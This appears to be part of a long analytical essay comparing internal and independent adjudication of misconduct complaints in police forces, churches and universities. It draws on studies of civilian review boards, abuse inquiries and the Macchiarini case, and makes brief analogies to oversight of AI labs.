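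Oversight bodies also need money and records to investigate effectively. Fairley, who once ran Chicago's civilian investigation agency, collected data on 16 investigating bodies. Among the 13 with five years of figures, the average budget was 0.58% of the police department's budget. The figure was 0.15% in Long Beach and 1.37% in San Francisco. On average, oversight bodies had one staff member for every 215 police employees.

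Some cities have tried to protect the budgets of civilian oversight agencies by law. Chicago guarantees its agency at least 1% of the police budget, yet the number of pending cases rose from 1,017 in 2017 to 1,835 in 2020. Staffing was also a problem, as more than a fifth of the agency's posts were empty on average and filling one could take a year. Fairley also warns that politicians treat a legal minimum as a maximum. She is clearly sympathetic to such agencies, but the backlog figures come from the agency's own annual report and reflect poorly on it.

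Few of the bodies she studied had direct access to police records. Most had to ask the department for the files they needed to investigate it, and waiting for those files was among the most common causes of delay. An agency with no direct access and too few investigators may uncover so little that a biased insider would be the better judge. A lab could put its outside reviewers in the same position by answering their requests slowly, even if it never refused one.

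### Two studies that seem to disagree

Hickman (2006) reported that city departments with a civilian review board sustained 6% of force complaints in 2002, while those without one sustained 11%. Terrill and Ingram (2015), in *Citizen Complaints Against the Police*, found that departments sustained more complaints when a civilian body reviewed the outcome. Most of the apparent conflict between these findings disappears on closer examination, as does most of the support that reformers or police unions could draw from them.

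Hickman's figures cover 496 city departments with at least 100 officers. About 19% had a board, and those departments received 158 force complaints per department, compared with 18 in the others. So the departments with boards were mostly much bigger, and big departments sustained a smaller share of complaints. The table shows how departments disposed of force complaints, in percent. The last row combines Hickman's three smaller size groups, weighted by number of complaints.

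| City departments | Sustained | Not sustained | Unfounded | Exonerated | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a review board | 6 | 42 | 23 | 18 | 10 |
| With 1,000 or more officers | 6 | 45 | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| Without a review board | 11 | 25 | 31 | 26 | 7 |
| With 100 to 999 officers | 12 | 21 | 30 | 29 | 7 |

The first two rows are almost the same, and so are the last two. Suppose that boards have no effect and that 90% of the complaints in cities with boards concerned departments of 1,000 or more officers. Department size alone would then produce sustain rates of about 7% with a board and 11% without. Size could easily explain the whole gap, though Hickman didn't publish the breakdown by both size and board needed to check this directly.

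Other differences in Hickman's tables might also reflect the habits of big cities rather than a real effect. Departments where complainants could appeal sustained 14% of force complaints, against 6% elsewhere. Departments with collective bargaining sustained 7%, against 15% in those without it. Hickman warned that agencies record complaints differently. *National Data on Citizen Complaints About Police Use of Force* (Hickman and Poore, 2015) later re-examined the quality of the national data.

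Terrill and Ingram had fewer departments but much better records. They collected two years of complaints from each of eight cities between 2004 and 2008 and coded them all the same way. They counted each allegation against each officer separately and included only investigated allegations from the public. They estimated how the odds of a sustained finding varied with the city's system, controlling for the type of allegation, such as force or discourtesy.

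| System | Cities | Sustained, all allegations | Sustained, force only | Odds compared with internal affairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal affairs alone | Columbus, Fort Wayne | 233 of 1,967 (12%) | 5 of 358 | – |
| Internal affairs or the officer's commanders | Colorado Springs | 81 of 813 (10%) | 1 of 189 | No clear difference |
| The same, with civilian review of outcomes | Charlotte, Knoxville, St. Petersburg | 143 of 769 (19%) | 6 of 188 | 78% higher |
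| The same, with an outside intake office | Portland | 28 of 1,285 (2%) | 4 of 263 | 80% lower |
| Internal affairs and outside investigators | Albuquerque | 120 of 729 (16%) | 5 of 110 | No clear difference |

A 78% increase in the odds would raise a sustain rate of 12% to about 19%. That is a large effect, and Terrill and Ingram sensibly suggest that internal investigators take more care when they know an outsider will read the file. The self-regulators in the earlier models behaved similarly when a government might step in.

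Each city had the same system throughout, so the comparison can't separate the effect of civilian review from anything else the three cities with civilian review had in common. St. Petersburg sustained 29% of allegations, while the other two together sustained 14%, barely more than the 12% under internal affairs alone. Those two do come out higher after adjusting for type of allegation, because they had relatively many complaints about force and discourtesy, which investigators rarely sustained. But Albuquerque had a citizen board that reviewed outcomes as well as outside investigators, and its odds weren't clearly different from those under internal affairs alone. Portland's result comes from a single city with many unfinished cases.

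A simpler reason the two studies don't contradict each other is that Hickman counted only complaints about force. In Terrill and Ingram's data, cities with civilian review sustained 6 of 188 force allegations, and cities with internal affairs alone sustained 5 of 358. Eleven sustained allegations are far too few to support a conclusion in either direction. Nearly all of the 78% comes from complaints about rudeness and breaches of procedure.

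Another proposed explanation for Hickman's gap is that cities create boards after scandals. The Council on Criminal Justice cites a survey in which nearly eight in ten bodies had begun that way. A department that dismisses complaints too readily would be more likely to have a scandal and then get a board, so the low sustain rate would have led to the board. This is plausible, but testing it would take figures from before and after each board began work, and Hickman had only one year of data. A third explanation is that the boards were too weak to matter, since only about a quarter of those in his data could investigate independently with subpoena powers. That could explain why boards had no effect, but not why departments with boards would sustain fewer complaints than those without. It also fits badly with Terrill and Ingram's finding that sustain rates were highest in cities where the oversight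 bodies only reviewed files.

One of Terrill and Ingram's comparisons is more persuasive because it is made within cities. After adjustment for the city and the type of allegation, the odds of a sustained finding were 39% lower when an officer's own commanders investigated than when internal affairs did. Commanders may protect people they work with, or they may better understand what happened. They also tend to get less serious cases, and the adjustment accounts for seriousness only roughly. Outside investigators were no more likely than internal affairs to sustain an allegation.

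Sustain rates don't measure how many findings are correct, so none of this establishes which system is more accurate. Terrill and Ingram found racial disparities that give reason to question whether the findings are sound. Allegations by Black complainants had 43% lower odds of being sustained than those by white complainants, and Black officers received 75% more sustained findings than white officers. The records are not enough to determine whether bias or differences in the underlying cases produced these disparities.

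### Whether an investigation changes what officers do

If complaint systems worked as intended, officers might behave better after an investigation, and behaviour is easier to measure than the truth of a complaint. In the unnamed city Mikdash studied, dispatchers had to send the nearest officer to each emergency call, so officers under investigation couldn't pick quieter calls. She compared how often calls ended in an arrest or the use of force just before and just after the first complaint against an officer. She also compared investigated officers with others over time.

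Neither comparison showed any change. Her main estimates rule out a drop of more than 25% in the use of force or more than 4% in arrests, so she could have missed a modest drop in force. She found no clear effect even when investigators had sustained the complaint or the department had suspended the officer.

The penalties may have been too mild to matter, since 63% of sustained allegations led to counselling. From the public's point of view, the department was also strict about the wrong things. Investigators sustained 52% of the first complaints against officers, an unusually high rate, but about three quarters of those complaints probably came from inside the department and concerned matters such as neglect of duty or gossiping. Excessive force accounted for about 20% of the complaints but only 1% of the sustained ones. An organization can evidently be willing to punish members who break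 its own rules and still rarely find that they harmed an outsider.

Mikdash notes that Rozema and Schanzenbach reached a different result, finding that officers received fewer complaints after investigators sustained one from a civilian. *Strengthening police oversight* (Jordan and Kim, 2025), a study of Chicago's civilian investigators, also suggests that some investigations can reduce later complaints. Chance largely determined which supervisor received a complaint, and some supervisors were better than others at obtaining the sworn statement that an investigation needed. When a complaint went to a supervisor who opened more investigations, the accused officer received fewer new complaints during the first three months.

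This is better evidence than a comparison of cities, because the officers were alike except for the supervisor they happened to be assigned. But fewer complaints could mean better conduct or just less police work. According to Mikdash, an earlier version of the Chicago study found that the investigations also reduced arrests by 4.4%, so officers were probably doing somewhat less of everything. Two studies in two cities with different outcome measures are not enough to show that officers respond to civilian investigators and ignore internal ones.

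Publishing disciplinary records seems to do little by itself to reduce misconduct. In 2020 New York State repealed section 50-a, the law that had kept police disciplinary records secret. Nahra (2025), in *This Is What Transparency Looks Like*, tracked misconduct in the New York City police before and after the repeal and found no reduction. The repeal coincided with a pandemic and mass protests against the police, which makes any before-and-after comparison unreliable. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on publication alone, particularly when the organization runs the database. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that the department restored more than 2,000 missing records to its public list after journalists exposed the problem, but removed the case numbers that outsiders need to follow a case.

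### What happens after the finding

A civilian body that sustains a complaint usually sends it back to the police to decide on discipline. The Council on Criminal Justice cites a survey in which 78% of oversight bodies thought police leaders listened carefully to their recommendations, but only 46% thought leaders frequently carried them out.

New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) is the largest investigating body in the country, with an average budget of over $17 million between 2016 and 2021. According to its *Semi-Annual Report 2025* (2025), its mandate is to recommend discipline when it substantiates misconduct. ProPublica found that Edward Caban, as police commissioner, repeatedly cut short disciplinary cases against officers accused of abuse. The independence of the investigation was of little use in those cases because the head of the organization under investigation still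 made the final decision.

If the chief imposes a penalty, the officer can often challenge it before an arbitrator, a private person whom the union and the employer choose together under the officers' contract. The arbitrator decides whether the employer had just cause for the penalty. The decision binds both sides, and courts rarely overturn it.

*Police Arbitration* (Rushin, 2021) collected 624 arbitration awards in police discipline cases from 2006 to 2020. Arbitrators reduced or overturned the discipline in 52% of the cases, and ordered the department to reinstate the officer in 46% of the dismissal cases. Earlier studies by Iris found similar results in Chicago and Houston, with reductions close to 50%, according to Civil Beat's *Police Arbitration Decisions Are Raising Concerns Throughout the Country* (2021).

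These figures cover only the penalties that officers appeal, presumably those they have the best chance of overturning, so they don't show that arbitrators undo half of all police discipline. Dolan Consulting Group examined 377 serious cases and found that arbitrators upheld 55% and attributed most of their reversals to faults in the department's investigation, procedure or consistency. By that account, the arbitrators were doing what an appeal body should do, and departments that want their dismissals upheld could start by investigating properly.

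Other explanations are less flattering. *Police Arbitration and the Public Interest* points out that arbitrators have no legal duty to consider the public interest and may exclude incriminating evidence under the labour contract. The method of appointment might also matter. Even an arbitrator who is independent of the police department has a reason to give the union and the employer each about half of what they want if he needs both to choose him again. Iris's numbers are consistent with that. The person who complained has no part in choosing him.

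### What complainants and officers think of the process

Reformers hope that complainants will accept an unwelcome result if the process is fair. Researchers tested this in "Ashton", their pseudonym for a city of about 100,000 people in the northeastern United States. Its nine-member civilian board reviews finished police investigations, can send them back, and reaches its own findings in public. In serious cases, the board appoints a civilian monitor who can accompany the police investigators. The researchers interviewed 110 of the 316 people who complained between 2001 and 2009.

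Only 18% of the complainants interviewed were satisfied with how the board and the police had handled their complaint. Half of those whose complaint the board upheld were satisfied with the outcome, compared with 9% of those whose case ended as not sustained or exonerated. Neither having a monitor nor attending the board's meeting made people noticeably happier with the process. This may be because they noticed little of what happened. Only about a third of those who had a monitor knew it, and only about half of those whose complaint was upheld knew that it had been. The researchers couldn't reach most of the complainants. Ashton's board also still relied on police investigators, so the interviews don't show how people would react to a process without the police.

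*Reconciling stakeholder interests in police complaints and discipline systems* (Prenzler, Mihinjac and Porter, 2013) brought together surveys on that question. Complainants were deeply dissatisfied with systems that the police ran or shared with outsiders, and both they and the general public strongly supported independent handling. That support does not show that complainants would be satisfied with the decisions an independent body reached. *Citizen Oversight, Procedural Justice, and Officer Perceptions of the Complaint Investigation Process* (De Angelis and Kupchik, 2007) found that police officers' satisfaction depended more on whether they thought the procedure fair and legitimate than on the result of their case. Their general attitude to civilian oversight made no difference. A fair outside procedure might therefore satisfy accused officers more easily than complainants.

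### Northern Ireland's police ombudsman

The Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland, which opened in 2000, was the first completely independent police complaints organization in the world. It has its own investigators and receives complaints directly, so the police control neither intake nor investigation. It was created as part of the peace process, when many Catholics had no confidence in a police force that judged itself.

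In a survey of complainants the office published in 2015, 50% were satisfied with the service, 59% felt that it had treated them fairly and 60% said they would use the system again. In surveys from 2007 and 2008, 17% of complainants in Denver and 32% in Portland, Oregon, felt fairly treated. The American cities had weaker oversight, so supporters of independence would expect this difference. But the surveys come from different countries and years, and nobody knows how the same complaints would have fared under the other system.

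Both sides have criticized the office. In 2011 government inspectors found that, although it was legally separate from the police, it had lost some of its independence in cases from the decades of conflict. They also found that staff had rewritten some reports to remove criticism of the police without explaining why. The inspectors recommended that the office suspend those investigations until it had fixed the problem, and the ombudsman at the time left the post early.

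Retired officers have made the opposite complaint. They went to court over a 2016 report in which a later ombudsman found collusion between police and the gunmen who murdered six men in a bar at Loughinisland in 1994. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in Belfast ruled that an ombudsman may investigate and report but may not declare officers guilty of crimes or misconduct. Those decisions belong to the courts and to disciplinary hearings, where the accused can defend themselves. So even this system, the usual example of full independence, separates the investigator from the judge, and the police service still holds the disciplinary hearings. Unlike most American boards, however, the ombudsman can order a hearing if the chief constable refuses.

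## Churches: what public inquiries found in the files

Police complaint statistics cover thousands of cases but rarely show which findings were right. Hardly any usable rates exist for churches, but several inquiries have read the letters and memos that church officials wrote while deciding cases, often decades earlier and without expecting outsiders to see them. These files sometimes show that a bishop believed a complaint and suppressed it anyway, something a sustain rate would not reveal.

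Governments and churches usually order inquiries after a scandal, so their findings are good evidence of how self-adjudication fails but poor evidence of how often it does. A bishop who promptly reported an allegation to the police is unlikely to appear in an inquiry's report.

### Two counts of abuse by Catholic priests

In June 2002, after newspapers had exposed a cover-up in Boston, the Catholic bishops of the United States adopted a charter on protecting children. It created a National Review Board of lay Catholics, which commissioned researchers at the John Jay College of Criminal Justice to measure the problem. *The Nature and Scope of the Problem of Sexual Abuse of Minors* (Terry, 2004) presented the results.

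Each diocese searched its own records and filled in a survey on every accused priest and every victim. The researchers did not read the files and never learned the names of the priests or the dioceses. According to the Diocese of Brooklyn's *John Jay College Reports on the Sexual Abuse of Minors*, 195 dioceses with 98% of the country's diocesan priests replied, as did 140 religious communities. The Christian Century's *Data bite* (2004) reported totals of 4,392 accused priests and 10,667 victims. The accused were about 4% of the priests who had served between 1950 and 2002. The totals cover accusations that nobody had withdrawn or shown to be false, most of which had never come before a court.

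The second count came from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that can compel evidence, normally to decide whether to bring criminal charges. Pennsylvania's attorney general convened it in 2016 to investigate the Catholic Church, and it obtained more than 500,000 pages of internal documents by subpoena, according to JURIST's *Pennsylvania grand jury report finds Catholic Church covered up more than 1,000 cases* (2018). Some came from what the church calls its secret archives, which held allegations and admissions of abuse. Only the bishop had the key, according to *Catholic Church's "secret archives" detail playbook for concealing abuse* (Battiste, 2018).

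| | John Jay study (2004) | Pennsylvania grand jury (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | A board that the bishops had created | The state attorney general |
| Who read the files | Diocesan officials | 23 jurors, with help from the FBI |
| Did investigators see names? | No | Yes |
| Area | Nearly the whole country | Six dioceses |
| Priests accused | 4,392 | 301 |
| Victims | 10,667 | More than 1,000 |

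The six dioceses contain only about 2% of American Catholics, but the grand jury's 301 priests equal about 7% of the John Jay total. The jurors looked at 70 years instead of 52, and victims had had another decade and a half to come forward. Pennsylvania also used to have many more priests for its size than most of the country. These differences could account for much of the gap, so the table is not enough to conclude that the dioceses held back names in 2004. Because the survey was anonymous, no one can check what any one diocese reported.

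The comparison is cleaner in Illinois, where dioceses had publicly listed 103 abusive clergy in 2018. State investigators then went through the dioceses' files and talked to survivors, and in 2023 the attorney general named 451. Part of the difference arose because dioceses had often left out members of religious orders, whom they don't directly supervise. But a parent checking the original lists to see whether a priest was safe would have found fewer than a quarter of the names the attorney general later published.

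Unlike any grand jury, the John Jay study covered dioceses without a scandal as well as those with one, and it remains the better source on how common accusations were. The subpoenaed files matter because the study's aggregate figures can't show how a particular bishop reached a particular decision.

### How bishops decided cases

The grand jury called the church's methods "a playbook for concealing the truth". The Los Angeles Times (2018) listed its seven steps, which cover almost every stage of a case. At intake, officials wrote "boundary issues" when they meant rape, which made an investigation seem hardly necessary. When there was an investigation, a fellow priest conducted it. Church-run centres treated the accused, who kept his housing and living expenses and might then move to a new diocese. Parishioners did not learn why he had left. Nobody told the police, so no outside case could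 begin.

WRAL's *Catholic Church Hid Abuse of 1,000 Children in Pennsylvania, Grand Jury Finds* reports that the priests who investigated their colleagues had no training in sexual abuse cases. The jurors also described advice to tell parishioners that a removed priest was on "sick leave" or had "nervous exhaustion", or to tell them nothing.

The bishops had the inside knowledge that is usually cited in defence of internal investigation. They kept the allegations, and sometimes the priest's own admission, in a locked cabinet. They resemble the judge in the earlier models who uncovers nearly everything and suppresses most of it. Better training would have helped the amateur investigators but not the bishops, who already had the information. A bishop who had once moved an accused priest also had a personal reason to reject the next complaint against that priest.

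Church leaders disputed this account. David Zubik, the bishop of Pittsburgh, denied any cover-up and said that the church had been transparent for 30 years. WHYY (2018) reported that Cardinal Donald Wuerl, who had led the diocese before Zubik, told his priests that he had met survivors and imposed a "zero tolerance" policy. The grand jury acknowledged that much had changed since about 2002 and that dioceses were reporting complaints to the police more promptly. The most damning examples in its report are mostly old, and only two of its cases had led to criminal charges when the report appeared.

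Priests named in the Pennsylvania grand jury report also objected that the process was unfair. A grand jury hears from prosecutors and doesn't have to hear a defence, and some of the accused had never been able to answer the allegations. In December 2018 Pennsylvania's supreme court ordered that eleven names stay permanently redacted, because publishing them would damage reputations without due process. Northern Ireland's police ombudsman faced a similar limit in the Loughinisland case. Access to every file helps an investigator establish what happened, but someone else still needs to judge the accused.

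### Whether abuse fell

The church's best evidence in its own favour is a steep drop in reported abuse. In the John Jay data, incidents peaked around 1980 and fell from the mid-1980s. Victims often wait decades before they complain, so when the data were published in 2004, some of that fall could have reflected complaints not yet made. Complaints have kept arriving since then, but most still concern the 1960s to the 1980s, so the decline looks real.

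The improvement is weak evidence that the 2002 reforms worked, because most of it came before them. It also doesn't show that internal judging works, since lawsuits and press coverage were growing over the same years and may have frightened bishops more than any charter did.

Yearly totals of complaints are even harder to interpret. The bishops' annual audit counted about 4,400 allegations in the year to June 2019, three times as many as the year before. More people came forward because the grand jury had just reported, several states were giving victims more time to sue, and some dioceses had opened compensation funds, not because abuse had tripled. Only 37 of the allegations came from people who were still minors. That number is more useful for judging the present system, although children are the least likely to complain.

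### Bishops who investigate bishops

The 2002 charter dealt with priests and deacons and included no way to judge a bishop. Pope Francis created one in 2019 with the decree *Vos estis lux mundi* ("You are the light of the world"), which he made permanent in 2023. The decree covers sexual abuse and its cover-up, and the Vatican's *Vos estis lux mundi* (2023) includes offences against vulnerable adults as well as children. The Catholic Register's *Pope Francis issues updated 'Vos Estis' text for handling abuse cases* (2023) explained that the 2023 text also made leaders of international lay movements answerable in the same way as bishops.

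A complaint against a bishop normally goes to the Vatican and to the metropolitan, the archbishop who presides over a group of neighbouring dioceses. The metropolitan asks the Vatican for authority to investigate. He may bring in lay experts, and he must step aside if he has a conflict of interest. When he finishes, he sends the file and his opinion to the Vatican, which decides what to do. If the complaint is against the metropolitan, the longest-serving bishop in the group takes his place.

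This is an improvement in at least two ways, because the bishop under suspicion no longer controls his own case and someone other than the investigator decides the outcome. Under this process, the archbishop of Saint Paul and Minneapolis investigated Michael Hoeppner, the bishop of Crookston in Minnesota, over his handling of abuse cases, and Hoeppner resigned at the pope's request in 2021.

But everybody with power in the process is still a senior churchman, or works for one. Metropolitans have usually known the neighbouring bishops for years and meet them at every bishops' conference. They may also face the same kind of complaint one day, which gives them a reason to set a forgiving standard. Involving lay experts is optional. The metropolitan has to tell a complainant the outcome on request, but the decree doesn't require anyone to publish it, so outsiders can't count how many bishops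 have been cleared or read why.

### The Southern Baptist list

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, has no bishops. Each congregation hires its own pastor and owns its own building. An Executive Committee runs the Convention's business between annual meetings. For years, it answered complaints about abusive pastors by saying it had no authority to act.

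In 2021 some 15,000 delegates from the churches forced an investigation of the Southern Baptist Convention's Executive Committee. Guidepost Solutions reported the results in *The Southern Baptist Convention Executive Committee’s Response to Sexual Abuse Allegations* (2022). Guidepost, a commercial investigations firm, worked for a task force made up largely of Baptist pastors, so it had less formal independence than a grand jury. But it had unusually good access. The Committee gave up its right to keep legal advice secret and handed over thousands of communications with its lawyers, according to the Convention's *List of Alleged Abusers*. The task force, not the Committee, published the report.

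The inquiry covered January 2000 to June 2021 and examined how national leaders had responded to complaints. It did not try to count abuse in the churches. Guidepost found that survivors had written, called and turned up at meetings for almost two decades, and that leaders had routinely disparaged them. Downen and Tedesco (2022) reported in *Bombshell 400-page report finds Southern Baptist leaders routinely silenced sexual abuse survivors* that leaders had also rejected reforms they privately thought could protect children, because the reforms might cost the Convention money in court.

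Meanwhile, a staff member was keeping a list of the accused, which had 585 names by August 2018. The last version had 703, and the staff believed 409 of those people had belonged to Southern Baptist churches at some point, according to *Southern Baptist Leaders Mishandled Sex Abuse Crisis, Report Alleges*. Guidepost found no sign that anyone had used the list to check whether the people on it were still in ministry.

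Roger Oldham, a former vice president of the Committee, told Baptist reporters that he had collected news stories about arrested ministers and that staff had sometimes considered posting them online to help churches with hiring, according to The Baptist Record. Much of the list therefore came from newspapers, not secret verdicts. This makes the leaders' conduct easier to explain but hardly better, because they had long rejected comparisons with the Catholic Church on the ground that Southern Baptist cases were few, even as Committee staff were counting those cases.

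The argument from autonomy is partly sound. The Convention can't dismiss a local pastor, and a national tribunal with that power would contradict Baptist beliefs about the church. But publishing a warning requires no authority over anyone. The Committee released the 205-page list four days after the Guidepost report appeared, and no congregation lost its independence. The Convention can also decide which churches belong to it. In 2023 it expelled Saddleback Church in California, one of its largest, for having a woman as a pastor.

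The lawyers seem to have worried that if the Convention started judging ministers, courts would hold it responsible for them. That fear can keep an organization from judging anything at all. A complaint then gets no judgment, rather than a biased one, because the organization says it has no judge.

In June 2022 delegates voted to create a public database of abusive ministers. Two years later the database was ready, but worries over insurance and liability had kept any names from being added. In February 2025 the Committee's new president, Jeff Iorg, said the database was not a current priority, and the Committee put its effort into training and a new abuse-prevention office. The investigation gave outsiders a credible account of the past, but the Committee and its lawyers still controlled the reforms that followed.

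### An independent board that the church could dismiss

The Church of England went further and set up an Independent Safeguarding Board. The Archbishops' Council, which manages the church's national business, created it after a public inquiry in 2020 criticized the church's record on safeguarding, the British term for protecting children and vulnerable adults. The Board started work in September 2021 with three members, one of them an advocate for survivors. All three worked under contracts with the Council.

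The Board's first chair resigned in March 2023 over accusations, which she denied, that she had mishandled personal data. An acting chair took over without consultation with the other two members, Jasvinder Sanghera and Steve Reeves. Sanghera and Reeves were already in a formal dispute with the Council when it sacked them and closed the Board in June, blaming a breakdown in working relationships. Premier Christian News reported that Sanghera accused the church of obstructing independent oversight.

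The Council then hired a barrister to find out what had happened. *Review of the Independent Safeguarding Board* (Wilkinson, 2023) describes the terms of her appointment. The Council's deputy legal adviser instructed her. The Council had agreed the basis of the main questions before she arrived, though she suggested changes and drafted most of the other terms herself. She kept her interview transcripts from the Council, and the terms guaranteed that her review would be published.

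She blamed how the Board was set up more than any person. The Church of England's *Safeguarding* (2024), a paper for the church's legislature, summarizes her view that the Council had created the Board in great haste, with an unclear legal status and no agreement on how independent it was. She found no attempt to frustrate the Board's work and did not think the Council had closed it to stop that work.

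Sanghera and Reeves refused to give evidence. Sanghera said the review was the Council "marking its own homework", and both objected that its terms of reference didn't explicitly cover their dispute notice or the effect on survivors. Wilkinson had told them she read the terms as covering both issues. She admitted that their evidence would very likely have made her account more detailed and nuanced.

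Wilkinson's criticism of the Council, her client, is easier to accept than her conclusion clearing it of bad motives, which she reached without the two main witnesses on the other side. She also reported that the Council had voted for the dismissals by eleven to four, with four members not voting. Church Times' *Report on demise of ISB is ‘partial’ say sacked members* (2023) notes that a church spokesperson had called the decision unanimous that July.

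Even if Wilkinson was right about motives, the Board's independence had lasted only until its relationship with the Council broke down. An oversight body that works properly will quarrel with the organization it oversees, sometimes bitterly. If the organization can dismiss the body's members because relations have broken down, they have to limit how often they quarrel with it. An AI lab that set up a review board on the same kind of contract would have the same power over its members, regardless of what it called the board.

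Survivors who were waiting for the Board to review their cases suffered most directly. The Council didn't know who they were and had made no adequate plan for them, and it later apologized. Jane Chevous, one of these survivors, said in December 2023 that she saw no prospect of anyone finishing the reviews. An outside review of her case was published in July 2026. Christian Today's *Independent review finds Church of England safeguarding response re-traumatised abuse survivor* reported that the review found the church had failed her repeatedly, first when she disclosed the abuse in 2001 and again in a later national investigation.

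Wilkinson recommended that the church have outside consultants design the governance of any future board, to avoid conflicts of interest. The Council accepted that it needed specialist advice but declined to outsource all of the work. It argued that outsiders would struggle with the church's complicated structure and that the Council would remain responsible for the result. Both points are fair, but they mean the church would again set the terms of its own scrutiny. Wilkinson also noted that nobody could properly appeal against a diocese's handling of a safeguarding case, and that reviewers' recommendations depended on the church "accepting" them. The Council agreed in principle that there should be a way to challenge such decisions.

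### The vote on moving safeguarding outside

In July 2023 the two archbishops asked Alexis Jay, who had chaired the public inquiry, how to make safeguarding independent. She reported in February 2024 that dioceses devoted very different resources to safeguarding and disagreed about how independent their safeguarding staff were of the bishop. She proposed two outside bodies, one to carry out safeguarding and one to scrutinize it.

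Pressure to act grew in November 2024, when Keith Makin, a former director of social services, published a review the church had commissioned five years earlier. It concerned John Smyth, a barrister who ran Christian holiday camps and severely beat at least 115 boys and young men in Britain and southern Africa. In 1982 a clergyman had interviewed victims and written an accurate report for a small circle of evangelical leaders. They kept it secret, and Smyth moved to Zimbabwe, where he abused more victims. He died in 2018 without facing trial. Makin concluded that senior church figures, including Justin Welby, the archbishop of Canterbury, knew of the abuse by 2013 and could and should have made sure the police investigated properly. Welby resigned within days of the review's publication.

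The General Synod, the church's legislature, voted on Jay's ideas in February 2025 and had two main options. Under Model 3, most of the national safeguarding team would move to an outside employer, and dioceses and cathedrals would keep their own staff. Under Model 4, the local staff would move too, which meant merging teams from 85 charities, according to Christian Today's *Church of England General Synod backs safeguarding reforms*. Both models included an external scrutiny body.

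Joanne Grenfell, the lead bishop for safeguarding, supported Model 4 because a single employer would bring consistency. Survivors' supporters wanted it because a safeguarding officer on the diocesan payroll might have to investigate a friend of the bishop. Among the opponents were more than 60 safeguarding professionals, who signed a letter pointing out that the public inquiry had asked for operational independence within dioceses and had not recommended a separate service, Church Times reported. A safeguarding charity warned that clergy and volunteers might stop feeling responsible for safety if it seemed to be somebody else's job. INEQE, an outside firm that audits dioceses for the church, found rapid improvement and recommended delivering safeguarding "from within" the church (Church Times, *Safeguarding best delivered ‘from within’ the Church, INEQE report finds*, 2025).

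These objections are stronger for preventing abuse than for judging accusations. A parish volunteer who needs advice about a youth club is probably better off with someone local who knows the building, but a woman who accuses the archdeacon needs someone whom the archdeacon's colleagues can't sack. Diocesan teams do both kinds of work, so when the Synod voted on who should employ them, it had to settle both questions at once.

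It chose Model 3 and asked for further work on Model 4, against the wishes of Grenfell and the archbishop of York. Christian Today's *Has the Church of England kicked independent safeguarding into the long grass?* reports that Martin Sewell, a lay member, said survivors would feel the decision like a "gut-punch".

The plan has since changed again. Christine Ryan, a regulation specialist whom the church appointed to lead the reforms, proposed a new national charity with a majority of independent members on its board. Its chief safeguarding officer would answer to an external regulator, not the board, for decisions on cases. Every diocese would use the same complaints process, with a final appeal to an ombudsman. This would fill the gap Wilkinson found. But local teams would stay with the dioceses, so the first person to look at a parish complaint would still usually be a diocesan employee.

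The Synod endorsed the plan in February 2026 by 345 votes to 1. It also rejected a deadline of July 2027 for the necessary legislation, according to Church Times' *Synod endorses new arrangements for independent oversight of church safeguarding* (2026). Grenfell argued that the deadline was inflexible and that her team hoped to move faster anyway.

Five months later INEQE's auditors reported real but uneven progress and asked for a firm deadline. Christian Today's *Church of England welcomes independent safeguarding audit* reported that the auditors told the church the main obstacle was a small group of influential senior officers in dioceses and certain individuals in the national church. The lead bishop for safeguarding welcomed the findings. By then the Synod had dissolved for elections, so the legislation will go to a new Synod.

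## Universities: misconduct cases before and after outside bodies took over

Research misconduct usually means fabrication (inventing data), falsification (manipulating or leaving out data) or plagiarism. American and British universities still decide for themselves whether their researchers have committed it, while Denmark and Sweden have given that decision to national boards. Other people can recheck these cases years later more easily than complaints about police officers or priests, because the papers, images and medical records often survive. In Sweden, such a check reversed a university's decision to clear a famous surgeon.

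### How Karolinska overruled its outside investigator

In 2010 the Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, recruited Paolo Macchiarini as a visiting professor. He also worked as a surgeon at the neighbouring Karolinska University Hospital, where in 2011 and 2012 he gave three patients synthetic windpipes coated with their own stem cells. All three later died. According to the university's timeline, *The Macchiarini case*, the hospital stopped the operations in 2013 and let his contract lapse. The university, however, renewed its contract with him.

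A Belgian researcher accused Macchiarini of misconduct in June 2014. Between June and September, four doctors at the hospital filed their own complaints, which covered seven of his papers. Three of the doctors had co-authored some of those papers. The doctors said that the papers' descriptions of patients' recovery contradicted the hospital's medical records.

The law made the head of the university, vice-chancellor Anders Hamsten, responsible for investigating. He sent the Belgian's complaint to the university's own ethics committee. The committee called it unsubstantiated, and Hamsten cleared Macchiarini of it in April 2015. For the doctors' complaints, he engaged an outsider, Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor from Uppsala University. Gerdin (2015), in *Statement of opinion on assignment ref. 2-2184/2014*, found misconduct, but his report was only advisory.

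Macchiarini and his co-authors replied with more than 1,000 pages of comments and documents. On 28 August 2015 Hamsten announced that the seven papers had flaws but that none amounted to misconduct. His reason was that Gerdin had lacked important data on the condition of two patients before and after surgery (Karolinska Institutet, 2015). The university also declined to consider whether Macchiarini had needed permits for the operations, because the definition of misconduct it used didn't cover permits. That question may have mattered more for the patients. An inquiry in 2016 concluded that the operations had been research, not ordinary health care.

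New evidence is a good reason to depart from an investigator's opinion, but Hamsten overruled Gerdin without asking for his view of it. *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case* (Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg, 2016), an inquiry commissioned by the university's board, criticized this omission and called the decision poorly justified. The inquiry also found that Karolinska had trouble supplying material Gerdin asked for and apparently didn't make sure he received all of it. An organization can therefore give an outside investigator an incomplete file and later overrule him because the file was incomplete. It isn't clear that this is what happened to Gerdin, since some of the records Hamsten relied on came from the first patient's doctors in Iceland.

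Hamsten was also a poor choice of judge. He and his predecessor had made it known that they wanted a permanent professorship for Macchiarini, and both had helped prepare his contracts. Swedish rules already directed universities to a national expert group on misconduct, but Karolinska referred none of its six misconduct cases involving Macchiarini to the group.

Gerdin reviewed the new material on his own initiative and told Hamsten in December 2015 that he stood by his finding. Nothing changed until January 2016, when *Vanity Fair* reported that Macchiarini had lied about his career and Swedish television broadcast a documentary about his patients. Hamsten resigned in February, the university reopened the case, and in March it dismissed Macchiarini. This time the university asked the national expert group for an opinion before ruling on the papers. It found Macchiarini guilty of misconduct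 in one of the seven in December 2016 and in the other six in June 2018. In 2023 an appeal court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for aggravated assault on the three patients.

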